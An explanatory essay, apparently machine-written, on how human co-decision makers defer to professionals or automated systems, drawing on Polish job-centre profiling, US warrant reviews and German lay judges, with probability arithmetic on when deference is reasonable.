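# Deference to professionals and the human review of automated decisions

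## What does it mean to approve a decision without making it?

Many decisions take effect only when a second person agrees to them, and that person often knows less about the matter than whoever proposed the decision. Citizens without legal training vote on verdicts beside career judges, company boards approve managers' plans, and caseworkers confirm scores calculated by a computer. In each case the law or the organisation's rules treat the second person as a decision-maker, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether they actually decide.

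From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort the unemployed into three "profiles", which determined what help a person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. About a third of the unemployed were assigned to the third profile, which shut them out of all the regular programmes. Counsellors could change a profile they disagreed with, but they had to type in a justification, and a notice highlighted in green warned them that the system registered every change. They changed 0.58% of profiles.

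Formally, a person decided every case. According to *Poland*, a report by the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, the program was at first only supposed to advise staff, who would make the final decision. But in many areas the program ended up making the final decision, while in others staff treated its score as one part of a wider diagnosis.

### The terms

The counsellor was a *co-decision maker*, a person whose vote or consent a decision formally requires alongside someone else's. Being consulted does not make someone a co-decision maker. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives an example. When Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it also set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter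 the algorithm's use. The *professional* is the trained person in a joint decision whose expertise the others lack. A computer program can fill the same role, however good or bad its expertise is.

Economists have terms for the gap between the counsellor's powers and her influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A chief executive who can veto any project but knows only what the division managers tell her has formal authority, while the managers have most of the real authority.

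Their model shows how one person can approve a decision that another has made. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort, which has a disutility for each of them. If the superior learns the facts, she picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his favourite, which is worth on average only a fraction α of B to her. Her expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the disutility of her effort. The second term covers the cases in which she approves a choice he has made. Suppose she is so busy that E is 0.1, while he is informed 80% of the time. She then approves his choice without knowing the facts herself in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of cases. This is reasonable because at least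 one of the projects would be very bad for her, so overruling him blindly is worse than accepting a proposal that partly suits her.

*Deference* means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without judging the merits oneself, as when a director votes for an accounting method because the finance chief recommends it. *Rubber-stamping* means approving as a matter of routine, without an examination that could have led to refusal, as when a manager signs every expense claim on a Friday without opening the receipts. The two overlap, but a person can do either without the other. The director may defer because she has read the papers closely and found them beyond her, and the manager may have no opinion of his staff's judgement. A *nominal approver* is someone recorded as approving something they did not examine, such as an outside examiner who signs off a thesis that arrived too late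 to read.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the output fails to flag. A radiologist makes the first kind of error when they misread a mammogram because the software suggested the wrong category. People often use the term more loosely. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The EDPS describes officers' frequent agreement with it as a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone can't establish that. We would need to know how often officers followed a rating they had reason to doubt.

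### Beside, above and after

A co-decision maker's position affects what she can know and what consequences she faces if she refuses. In a *mixed court*, professional judges deliberate and vote together with *lay judges*, citizens without legal training who sit as judges. Both hear the same witnesses, so a lay judge can compare her own impressions with her colleague's. But she knows less law than the professional, and rules of procedure determine whether she can read the case file and which of them votes first. If she votes second, she already knows what the professional thinks. A joint judgment usually carries one set of reasons, which the professional is better placed to write. Where deliberations are secret, nobody outside the court can hold her vote against her.

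Boards of directors and judges who sign search warrants rank above the people whose proposals they approve. The judge knows more law than the police officer, but she may know nothing about the investigation beyond what is in the officer's affidavit, a sworn written statement. In both cases, the proposer speaks first and writes the file. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who investigates in parallel with her subordinate from one who waits for his report and builds on it. Waiting usually takes less of her time, but it can leave her too little time to do anything except accept. Directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report are in that position. The application already contains reasons to approve, so a superior who refuses has to find her own reasons. As for punishment, a board formally answers to shareholders, but Aghion and Tirole call their control over it limited.

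A reviewer sees a machine's output only after it is produced, and can question the program only as far as its designers have allowed. Because nobody can discipline a program either, the duty to explain and the risk of blame both tend to fall on the reviewer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as mediation by someone with the competence and the authority to change the output. The Polish counsellors had the authority to change the output in the software, but conditions in the office limited it. The EDPS lists excessive workloads, insufficient training, no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

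In practice, the same person sometimes acts both before and after the program. The Polish counsellor entered two thirds of the answers that the program scored, and then accepted its score.

### Four signs of rubber-stamping, none of them proof

Researchers can't observe a reviewer's thinking directly, so they infer rubber-stamping from how often she rejects or changes decisions, how long she spends on each case, whether she had access to the evidence, and whether rejecting a decision requires more justification than approving it.

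The *override rate* is the share of recommendations or decisions that a reviewer changes. In a panel, the nearest equivalent is the rate of dissent. The override rate is the easiest of these traces to count and probably the easiest to misread, because a low rate can look damning even when the reviewer is careful. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley's *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025) examined how American judges review police applications for search warrants and found that 98% of reviews eventually ended in approval. On first submission the figure was a little over 93%, so as many as one application in twenty failed at first and passed later. A count of final outcomes would miss those refusals. Weak applications may also be dropped before they reach a judge, in which case even a careful judge would approve nearly everything. A police union president claimed that applications pass through several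 levels of review on their way to the judge. *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018), a critical Techdirt article on electronic warrants, found that this was common in some jurisdictions and left to the officer's choice in others.

The Polish figure of 0.58% has a different weakness in that it understates counsellors' influence on the outcome. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to and had been willing to. Counsellors also affected scores in ways that weren't recorded as overrides. They reworded questions, sometimes skipped those whose answers they thought they knew, and had to turn conditional replies into plain ticks. For example, someone who would commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough might or might not count as "ready" to commute. The evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't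 show how many results counsellors influenced this way. A low override rate is also consistent with attentive review of a system that is seldom wrong.

Time per case seems a more direct measure. In the warrant study the median review lasted three minutes, and one warrant in ten was open for a minute or less before the judge approved it. In Poland the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. But the time a review needs depends on the task. As the EDPS points out, checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. The Polish figure also covers the interview, and nobody seems to have timed how long the counsellor took to look at the result and accept it.

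A better test than speed is whether judges spend longer on longer affidavits. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) quotes de Figueiredo as saying that one would expect them to, but that the correlation is "extremely weak". This is harder to explain away than speed, although experienced judges may know which pages are boilerplate. Even that would hardly explain many of the one-minute approvals. The review times come from digital timestamps, and their medians hide variation. A review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes substantial disparities between judges. Some may be reading carefully while others just sign, so a single figure for the whole bench wouldn't describe either group.

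Careful review requires access to the evidence, but access doesn't prove that the review took place. An examiner who received a thesis a month ago may still not have opened it. In Poland, the counsellor had evidence the program lacked, because she met the unemployed person face to face. She could still be unable to tell whether the score was right, because, according to the EDPS, the system presented its results in ways that made their accuracy hard to assess.

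Polish counsellors had to write an explanation, which the ministry could inspect, only when they disagreed with the program. With an average of 234 unemployed people to each counsellor, even a few minutes of typing was a burden, and AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will*, a paper on autonomy, argues that organisations can shift the burden of justification until departing from a machine's recommendation becomes "institutionally costly". Such a rule gives staff an incentive to agree, though some will respond to it more than others. It may also have a legitimate purpose, since Poland's policymakers introduced the program partly because they thought the old system left staff too much room for arbitrary choices, and requiring reasons is an ordinary way to limit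 those.

These signs are stronger evidence together. If reviewers approve quickly, spend no longer on long files and have to justify only their refusals, it is hard to believe they are reading carefully. Even then, the cause may lie partly or wholly outside the individual reviewer. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same Polish system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If that is right, looking for automation bias in individual counsellors would miss much of what kept them from intervening.

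### What a second decider is for

How much this matters depends on why somebody wanted a second decider. The most common reason is to catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and describes their human overseer as quality control against mistaken or biased predictions. He doubts that this works, because he reads most of the research as suggesting that people can't do it reliably. A reviewer who never examines anything can't catch errors, and she may do harm if her presence persuades an agency to adopt a poor system that it would otherwise have rejected.

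A second decider may also bring in considerations that the first one leaves out. Lay judges can bring ordinary citizens' sense of fairness into a court, and caseworkers can respond to circumstances that the writers of a rule did not foresee. The Polish questionnaire offered 22 possible reasons why a person found it hard to take up work, but these did not include homelessness or a criminal record, both of which counsellors encountered regularly. Counsellors used their discretion to work around the gap, but this left applicants no better off. Some ticked the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the score, although that profile offered hardly any help.

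Legitimacy concerns how a decision looks to the people it affects. Green cites research in which people judged algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, so a human decision-maker may make a result more acceptable even when she changes nothing. This works only if people know that she is there and what she is doing. But the Polish ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire from the unemployed so that they would not game it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed one man who did not know his profile and had to ask the researcher what the profiles were.

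Finally, an organisation may want someone who answers for the result. A signature can serve this purpose even if the signer has examined nothing, so it is open to abuse. Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies push responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto junior staff. In the Polish system, unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, and counsellors had to explain themselves in the software only when they changed one, so they were accountable mainly for disagreeing with it.

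## How often do non-experts overrule the professional they decide with

Mixed courts are a good place to study this because their lay judges have real votes and researchers have been questioning them for more than fifty years. Germany has about 60,000 lay judges in its criminal courts alone. *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (Machura, 2016) describes the typical panel as one professional judge and two lay judges. The lay judges serve for five years and usually sit on four to eight days a year. They vote on guilt, the sentence, points of law and procedure.

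A conviction needs a two-thirds majority, which is two votes in a panel of three. Two lay judges who agree can therefore convict or acquit whatever the professional thinks. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, adds that the professional cannot annul the result, even an obviously wrong conviction. Two lay judges have less power in larger panels.

| Panel | Professional judges | Lay judges | Votes needed | What two united lay judges can do alone |
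|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower criminal court | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 | Convict or acquit |
| Grand criminal chamber | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 to convict | Prevent a conviction |
| Administrative court | 3 | 2 | 3 of 5 | Nothing, unless a professional joins them |

Machura considers it proven that lay judges have the most influence when they clearly outnumber the professionals. When lay judges are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can decide the case among themselves.

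Even in a panel of three, the professional has the advantage at every stage before the vote. He reads the case file, forms a theory from it and tests that theory in open court. He questions the witnesses first and later leads the deliberation. Lay judges in criminal courts don't normally see the file, which makes it hard for them to know what to ask, and they seldom ask anything. Ignorance of the law can't be the whole reason, because junior professional judges, whose careers depend on the presiding judge, tend to keep quiet too.

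Other German courts let lay judges read the file, but many lay judges don't read it. In 2000 Machura surveyed 301 lay judges in administrative courts, where citizens challenge decisions by public authorities. 23% had read the file before their most recent hearing, 28% had read it during the hearing and 10% had done both.

German law also requires lay judges to vote before the professional judge, or straight after the judge who reports on the case, presumably to stop them from simply following the professional. But the rule can't have much effect, because panels rarely hold a formal vote. Their members talk until everyone seems to agree, and by then the judge leading the discussion has usually made his view clear.

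### How often lay judges disagree

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges whether they would have decided cases differently from the jury. For *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), Casper and Zeisel surveyed presiding judges in Germany about their experience with lay colleagues. Machura quotes Casper's conclusion that German lay judges "exercise independent judgment" and serve a purpose comparable to that of American juries. Yet Iberl and Kinzig (2023), in *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess*, cite Casper and Zeisel's research as evidence that lay judges have rather little influence on the outcome.

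Both readings may be right. Casper and Zeisel also found that the judges on a panel generally start deliberating with a similar impression of the case, especially if the defendant has pleaded guilty, so a lay judge could think for herself in every trial and still hardly ever change a result.

German criminal courts hear many cases that leave little to disagree about. The police and prosecutors drop weak cases, and a judge then reads the file and decides whether the rest should go to trial. Guilty pleas also reach the panel, whereas plea bargaining in the United States keeps them away from juries. German lay judges would therefore disagree with professionals less often than American jurors do, even if they were just as independent. Like the professionals, most lay judges are middle-class and well educated, and many are in their fifties or sixties, so the two groups may weigh a case in much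 the same way.

The most direct estimate of disagreement in Machura's review comes from Glöckner and Landsberg, whose 67 lay judges said they would have preferred a different outcome in 4 to 5% of cases. That looks low beside Machura's own surveys of the lower criminal courts in Bochum and Frankfurt in the 1990s, in which more than 70% of lay judges said at least some cases would have ended differently without lay participation. About half of the administrative lay judges said the same.

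"At least some cases" could mean very few, though. Someone who disagrees in 5% of trials, independently from one trial to the next, has a 72% chance of disagreeing at least once in 25 trials. Machura's respondents also reported changed results rather than private disagreements, and they may have counted other lay judges' influence as well as their own. So his figures are compatible with lay judges changing the outcome in only a few percent of cases.

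Machura objects to judging mixed courts by how often lay judges outvote professionals. In his view, the culture of German courts favours agreement, and people often leave a deliberation feeling that the decision is roughly what they had in mind. If a lay judge's doubts persuade the professional to propose a shorter sentence, nobody records a dissent. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* (Machura, Kutnjak Ivkovic and Hans, 2023) lists the chance for a panel to discuss the case among the main arguments for lay participation, and discussion can affect a decision without a vote. The objection is fair but hard to test, because a lay judge who had no effect could leave with the same feeling.

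### What almost 9,000 lay judges reported

Iberl and Kinzig ran an online survey of 8,759 German lay judges, nearly all of them in office at the time. Half had taken part in ten trials or fewer since 2014. The table counts those who tended to agree with a statement as agreeing, and those who tended to disagree as disagreeing.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I usually relied on the professional judges' assessments and went along with them | 83% | 15% |
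| I often felt superfluous | 12% | 87% |
| I had enough opportunity to put forward my opinion in deliberations | 94% | 6% |
| I often held a different opinion from the professional judges | 15% | 84% |
| I usually had the chance to exert real influence on the judgment | 73% | 24% |
| The presiding judges accepted me as an equal | 83% | 16% |

The statement in the first result combines going along with the professional and relying on the professional, so agreement with it isn't clear evidence of mass deference. A lay judge who reached the same conclusion by herself went along with the professional without relying on him or her. Three quarters of those who agreed chose the weaker answer, that the statement "tends to" apply. The fourth result makes the first less worrying, since a lay judge who rarely holds a different opinion rarely has one to give up. But a lay judge who waits to hear the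 professional before forming a view won't hold a different opinion either, and the survey can't distinguish her from one who agreed after careful thought.

Iberl and Kinzig are sceptical about the 73% who felt they had influence. In an earlier study of German youth courts by Lennartz, professional judges rated lay influence well below what the lay judges claimed. Iberl and Kinzig suggest that professionals may be good at making lay colleagues feel influential even when they are not. But professionals also have reasons to play down what lay judges contribute. Around 1970, some judges told the researcher Ekkehard Klausa that no skilful judge lets himself be outvoted, and that this happens only to the young and inexperienced. Judges who believe that probably forget some of the times they were outvoted.

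Another question in the survey suggests that some lay judges go along with decisions they don't like. Asked about the judgments they had taken part in, 28% thought them too lenient on the whole, or rather lenient, and fewer than 2% thought them harsh. In a panel of three, two lay judges who wanted a longer sentence could have imposed one. Yet only 15% said they had often held a different opinion from the professionals. Some lay judges may have kept their doubts to themselves or been persuaded by the professional. The responses could also have arisen without deference, if the other lay judge disagreed, the panel was larger, or the respondent thought the law itself too lenient.

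The answers about case files are similarly hard to interpret. Just over 80% of respondents felt they knew the most important points of a case without having read the file, but people who have never seen a file will find it hard to judge what a summary leaves out. Of the 1,870 people who answered a request for suggested improvements, 432 asked for fuller briefings or more information in advance, and 294 wanted to see documents such as the file or the indictment.

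These respondents were probably keener than most. More than 80% had applied for the office, and Iberl and Kinzig suspect that the invitation appealed especially to the better educated. Such people would probably speak up more than the average citizen, so the survey is less likely to exaggerate how often lay judges go along with the professional.

### Who gives way

Deliberations are confidential, so nobody can reliably count how often a panel starts out divided. Rennig relies on anecdotal evidence that lay judges have almost no chance of prevailing unless they agree with each other from the outset. A professional judge in the minority has a good chance of persuading one of the two lay judges, while a lay judge in the minority is more likely to give in than to persuade the others.

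The voting rule helps to explain this, because the professional is overruled only if both lay judges vote against him. If both disagree with him at first, he needs to persuade only one of them. If only one disagrees, he already has a majority, and the dissenter faces both a fellow lay judge and the panel's only lawyer. Suppose each lay judge privately and independently disagreed with the professional in 5% of trials. Both would disagree with him in only one trial in 400. Real disagreements will coincide more often because both lay judges have heard the same witnesses, but overruling the professional must still be much rarer than disagreeing with him.

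The professional judge also has arguments that lay judges can't easily check. He can tell them how courts usually decide such cases, or warn them that the appeal court will see the matter differently. One lay judge in Machura's study said that colleagues often asked the judge how similar cases had been decided, and that he could steer the result by his answer. It makes sense to ask, because treating similar offenders alike is part of a fair sentence. A lay judge who changes her mind on learning the usual range may have been persuaded by a good reason, but she has to take the judge's word for what that range is.

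Whether lay judges defer to the professionals depends partly on the question. According to a study by Maira Baderschneider that Machura cites, lay judges in the administrative courts don't vote against the law once the professionals have explained that it is unequivocal. They seem more willing to object when a person has been treated unfairly or the likely result looks unjust, though Machura found this in the administrative courts but not in his earlier study of criminal courts.

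Machura also analysed which administrative lay judges had got a dissenting view accepted. Success was more common among those who had studied at least part of the file, younger lay judges, those who spoke up more often, and those who had been given enough opportunity to state their view and felt accepted by the professionals. Lay judges who said that the court's decisions matched their expectations also reported more success, which Machura takes to mean that strongly divergent ideas tended to fail. Years of service made no difference. These findings rely on lay judges' own accounts, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a person whose argument has just prevailed is likely to feel accepted.

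Personality seems to have a limited effect on whether lay judges dissent. Machura measured how readily they accepted authority, a trait social psychologists call power distance orientation. In the administrative courts, those who accepted authority more readily voiced dissent less often, but the trait was not a major influence overall, and in Bochum it had no significant effect. A presiding judge's manner can also silence confident people. Klausa found that an authoritarian presiding judge silences everybody, including the junior professionals.

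When lay judges outvote the professional, he may still be able to get their decision overturned. He gives the reasons for the judgment, and Rennig points out that he can use them to make an appeal more likely to succeed if he voted against the acquittal, conviction or lenient sentence. Machura lists cruder methods. A judge can put obvious mistakes into the written judgment, let the losing side know that he disagreed, or announce the verdict with a "nevertheless" so that everyone in court realizes he was outvoted. It is unknown how many judges do such things, and Rennig called for research into whether any do. Lay judges who know that a professional could respond this way may decide that winning the vote isn't worth the argument.

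### Deals made without the lay judges

Lay judges can't overrule a decision made in their absence. German criminal courts may make deals with the prosecution and the defence, typically a lighter sentence in return for a confession. The whole court, including its lay judges, must propose the deal. Iberl and Kinzig's respondents reported deals in about a quarter of their trials, and said that on average they had been present with a chance to influence the result in only two deals out of three. In 14% of deals, the others had negotiated without them although they were on the premises.

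Iberl and Kinzig combine the first two figures. If a quarter of trials involve a deal, and a third of deals leave out the lay judges, then about one judgment in twelve rests on a deal that the law doesn't allow. They warn that this estimate is rough, because lay judges may mistake a preliminary conversation for a binding deal, and the professionals can hold some conversations before the trial without them.

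Most lay judges said they had been involved either in every deal or in none. This may reflect the habits of particular courts or judges. Lay judges in Bavaria took an active part in 71% of deals on average, and those in Hamburg in 42%. But many respondents had seen very few deals, and anyone who had seen just one could only answer "all" or "none".

Of the 1,482 lay judges who answered the survey question about the reasons given for their exclusion, 599 said they had been given none. Another 434 said the talks took place outside the hearing, for example by telephone beforehand, during lunch or in the corridor. To reject the deal when they come in, the lay judges have to reopen what three lawyers have already settled. They are entitled to do that, but only a small minority told Iberl and Kinzig that they could decisively influence whether a deal came about or what was in it.

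Even lay judges who knew what had been agreed often failed to notice that it was forbidden. The law forbids deals about the verdict, the exact length of a sentence or a promise not to appeal. Of 6,034 lay judges who answered questions about the content of deals, 69% reported a specific agreement on at least one of these points. Yet respondents had doubted whether a deal was permissible in only about one case in ten. Some may have misunderstood the legal terms in the questionnaire, but that would also make them a weaker check on deals. Iberl and Kinzig compare lay judges' role in deals to that of extras on a stage.

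In 2014 the Federal High Court began systematically overturning judgments based on deals. Machura hoped that trial judges might become more cautious and leave more to be decided in the hearing, where lay judges take part. Iberl and Kinzig's survey can't show whether this happened, because it was the first of its kind on deals and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

### Why the professional's opinion carries more weight

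Status characteristics theory, from sociology, offers an explanation for this pattern that doesn't depend on the professional being right. According to the theory, people with a shared task can't measure one another's ability directly, so they decide whose opinion to trust by attributes they can see. Some of these, such as legal training, concern a particular skill, while others, such as occupation, age or gender, lead people to make broader assumptions about how capable someone is.

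Members of a group tend to treat any attribute that distinguishes them from each other as relevant unless something shows that it isn't. They combine these attributes into an expectation of how much each person will contribute, which affects whom they ask for an opinion, how seriously they take the answer and who backs down in a disagreement. The expectation also tends to confirm itself, because a person who is expected to contribute little gets few chances to show otherwise.

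This predicts that lay judges in a mixed court will defer to the professional even where his training is of little use. Legal training helps in deciding whether an act counts as robbery or theft, but it is less obviously useful for deciding whether a witness is lying. One experienced judge cited by Machura thinks lay judges are no less qualified than professionals to work out what happened and to choose a punishment within the legal limits. If lay judges give way on those questions as readily as on points of law, the professional's status is influencing them more than his expertise warrants.

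Sanja Kutnjak Ivković, who studied mixed courts in Croatia, applied the theory to them in 1999. Machura uses it to explain why professional judges think more highly of lay judges with relevant expertise. Commercial courts appoint people with business experience, and in labour courts half of the lay judges represent employers and half represent workers. They know how a workplace operates, perhaps better than the professional does, so the professional has reason to expect useful contributions from them. According to one study, commercial lay judges take an active part in hearings and deliberations.

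This contrast fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that expertise makes the difference. Lay judges in labour and commercial courts can also read the file, while most lay judges in criminal courts can't. Youth courts come closer to separating expertise from access to the file, because they are criminal courts that look for lay judges with experience of bringing up or teaching young people. Iberl and Kinzig found that youth lay judges had taken an active part in 70% of deals, compared with 65% for lay judges in adult courts. The gap is small, and taking part in a deal is a weak measure of influence.

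Other findings fit the theory less well. Gender and formal education are standard examples of status characteristics, but neither helped explain which administrative lay judges got a dissenting view accepted. Perhaps the gap between lawyers and everyone else is so wide that smaller differences among lay judges hardly matter. A 1984 study of labour courts found that even expert lay judges sometimes regarded the professional as the superior expert.

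Professionals may also have a practical reason to keep control. In a 2016 interview study of Chinese lay assessors, Xin He argued that judges won't share power with assessors because judges are held responsible for the outcome and assessors are not. On this account, training the assessors or letting them read the file would not be enough to change the judges' behaviour, because judges would still expect to be blamed for the assessors' mistakes.

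### Judges who depend on someone else's knowledge

Judges are sometimes the less informed party themselves, as when American judges review police applications for search warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges refused almost 7% of these applications on first submission, a little more than the 4 to 5% of cases in which Glöckner and Landsberg's lay judges would have preferred a different result.

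The two figures are still useful to compare, although one counts refusals and the other counts preferences that a lay judge may never voice. A judge reviewing a warrant can refuse it alone, whereas a lay judge needs an ally and must keep that ally's support through a discussion led by the professional. Refusing a warrant on first submission may also matter little, because the police can correct the application and try again. Both figures come from cases that others may have filtered beforehand.

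German professional judges may defer as well. In 1995 the legal scholar Bernd Schünemann argued from experiments that they tend to follow the prosecutor's opinion. Some German jurists oppose showing lay judges the case file before the trial because they think reading it prejudices judges. Machura replies that the same argument would justify keeping it from the professionals too. If Schünemann is right, three judges who agree on a conviction may not have assessed the case independently, since the lay judges may have followed the professional, who had followed the prosecutor.

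## When is deference reasonable, and what does a deferring reviewer add?

Lay judges who follow the professional judge, or a professional judge who follows the prosecutor, may be acting reasonably. People rely on someone else's word for most of what they believe about medicine, engineering or law, and they would often do worse if they worked it out for themselves.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think someone else has that evidence. His main example is a physics article with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors don't know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. If these physicists know their own result, they know it partly by trusting each other.

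Hardwig calls thinking for oneself on every subject a romantic ideal and argues that in practice it would leave a person with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He says a layman may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether they are any good, even if the layman still believes an objection after the expert rejects it. This rule is demanding for a lay judge, because it would make her vote a formality on any point within the professional's expertise.

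He does allow a layman to refuse to defer for reasons that concern the expert personally, such as having an interest in the outcome, lying or covering for colleagues. He also points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A judge who signs a warrant because three supervisors have approved it has a good reason only if at least one of them examined it.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to Hardwig's description of the layman's trust as blind. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layman can use: how well the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree, what credentials the experts have, what their interests are, and how often they have been right before. On interests, he cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those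 sponsored by drug companies. He thinks past record may be the best guide, because a layman can often check a prediction that he couldn't have made himself. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day.

Many co-decision makers have little of this evidence. A judge reviewing a warrant application hears only from the police, so she has no rival argument to compare with theirs. A lay judge may never find out whether the defendant committed the crime. They are left to judge the case itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to Goldman, calls this "extremely unpromising" because training gives experts a significant edge.

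### When the reviewer disagrees

Some arithmetic shows how large that edge has to be. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The professional is right with probability p, the reviewer is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so in a disagreement the professional is right with probability

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)].

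With p = 0.95 and r = 0.80, this is 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%. The reviewer should therefore defer whenever they disagree, and the same is true for any p greater than r. But if she always defers, the decisions are exactly as accurate as they would have been without her.

A reviewer who should defer to the professional still has useful information. When the two agree, they are right 98.7% of the time. They disagree in only 23% of cases, but those cases include four fifths of the professional's errors. If a second professional, equally good and independent, decided the disputed cases, the overall error rate would fall from 5% to 2.15%. The reviewer can therefore help by reporting her disagreement, but this benefit disappears if she defers silently.

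The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a criminal trial, if there is an 83% chance that the professional is right to convict, there is a 17% chance that the defendant is innocent. Take 1,000 defendants, half of them guilty. If the professional decides alone, he convicts 25 innocent people and acquits 25 guilty ones. If a conviction needs both votes, the court convicts 5 innocent people and acquits 120 guilty ones. Requiring both votes leads to many more mistakes in total, but anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one should prefer that rule. The lay judge can then reasonably vote to acquit while believing that the professional is probably right. Her doubt should carry less weight if most defendants are guilty. If nine in ten are, the chance of guilt after the same disagreement is 98%.

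Deferring every time is also wrong if the reviewer knows something the professional doesn't. Suppose that in one case in ten the file omits a fact that the reviewer learned by meeting the person. In those cases the professional is right 60% of the time and the reviewer 90%. Across all cases, the professional can still be right 95% of the time and the reviewer only 80%. If the reviewer follows her own judgment in just those cases and defers in the rest, the overall error rate falls from 5% to 2%. But she has to recognise which cases they are, and a reviewer who overestimates her own insight would quickly lose that gain.

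### Copied votes

Two lay reviewers can sometimes improve on a professional when neither could do so alone. Suppose the professional is right 80% of the time, each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and all three judge independently. The majority is right if all three are right (39.2%), if the professional and only one reviewer are right (33.6%), or if both reviewers are right and the professional is wrong (9.8%). The majority is therefore right 82.6% of the time, more often than the professional alone. If even one reviewer copies the professional, the figure drops to 80%, because the professional then controls two of the three votes.

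The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called his jury theorem, in 1785. If voters all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

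Neither condition is easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that adding less competent members can make a group worse. If a professional is right 95% of the time, two lay judges are each right 80% of the time, and all three vote independently, the majority is right in 94.4% of cases, slightly less often than the professional alone. When the two lay judges agree with each other, they should outvote the professional only if each is right at least a little over 81% of the time.

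A secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, because voters who have never spoken to each other may still have heard the same witness. If she is a convincing liar, she may fool all of them. In a version of the theorem that allows for this, larger groups still do better, but the quality of the evidence they share limits their accuracy. If that evidence is misleading in 5% of cases, even an enormous jury will get about 5% of cases wrong. The same limit applies to a caseworker who sees only the data the program has already used.

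Copying can be partial, as in a model the encyclopedia describes, where each of the other voters copies an opinion leader with some probability. If each lay judge in the 80-70-70 panel copies the professional half the time, both vote independently in only a quarter of cases, and the gain shrinks from 2.6 to about 0.65 percentage points. But Estlund warns in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of an opinion leader doesn't easily settle whether votes are independent.

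Goldman offers a more direct test of whether a second person's agreement is evidence that the professional is right. The test compares how likely she is to agree with him when he is right and when he is wrong. Her agreement should multiply the odds that he is right by the ratio of these two probabilities. The independent reviewer with 80% accuracy agrees with him in 80% of the cases where he is right and 20% of those where he is wrong, so her agreement multiplies the odds by four, from 19:1 to 76:1. Someone who always copies him agrees in every case, so her agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true if she agrees with him only 40% of the time, as long as she is as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right.

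A reviewer doesn't have to start from scratch. Goldman also counts someone who listens to the professional's reasons, thinks of objections he never considered, and agrees because she finds that those objections fail. Her agreement counts because she could have caught a mistake.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this test isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement from at least one kind of follower seems informative. When a nurse who has worked with ten surgeons always trusts the same one, we learn something about that surgeon, even if she has no view of her own about a particular operation. A deferring reviewer's agreement would rarely be informative in this way, because she usually can't choose whose decisions she reviews.

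### Errors caught and errors added

A reviewer who does intervene will sometimes change decisions that were right. Let e be the error rate before review, d the share of errors she corrects and f the share of correct decisions she spoils. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 20% of a system's errors and wrongly changes only 1% of its correct decisions. The table shows her effect on 10,000 decisions by systems of different quality.

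| Error rate before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 90 | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 1.95% | 4.95% |
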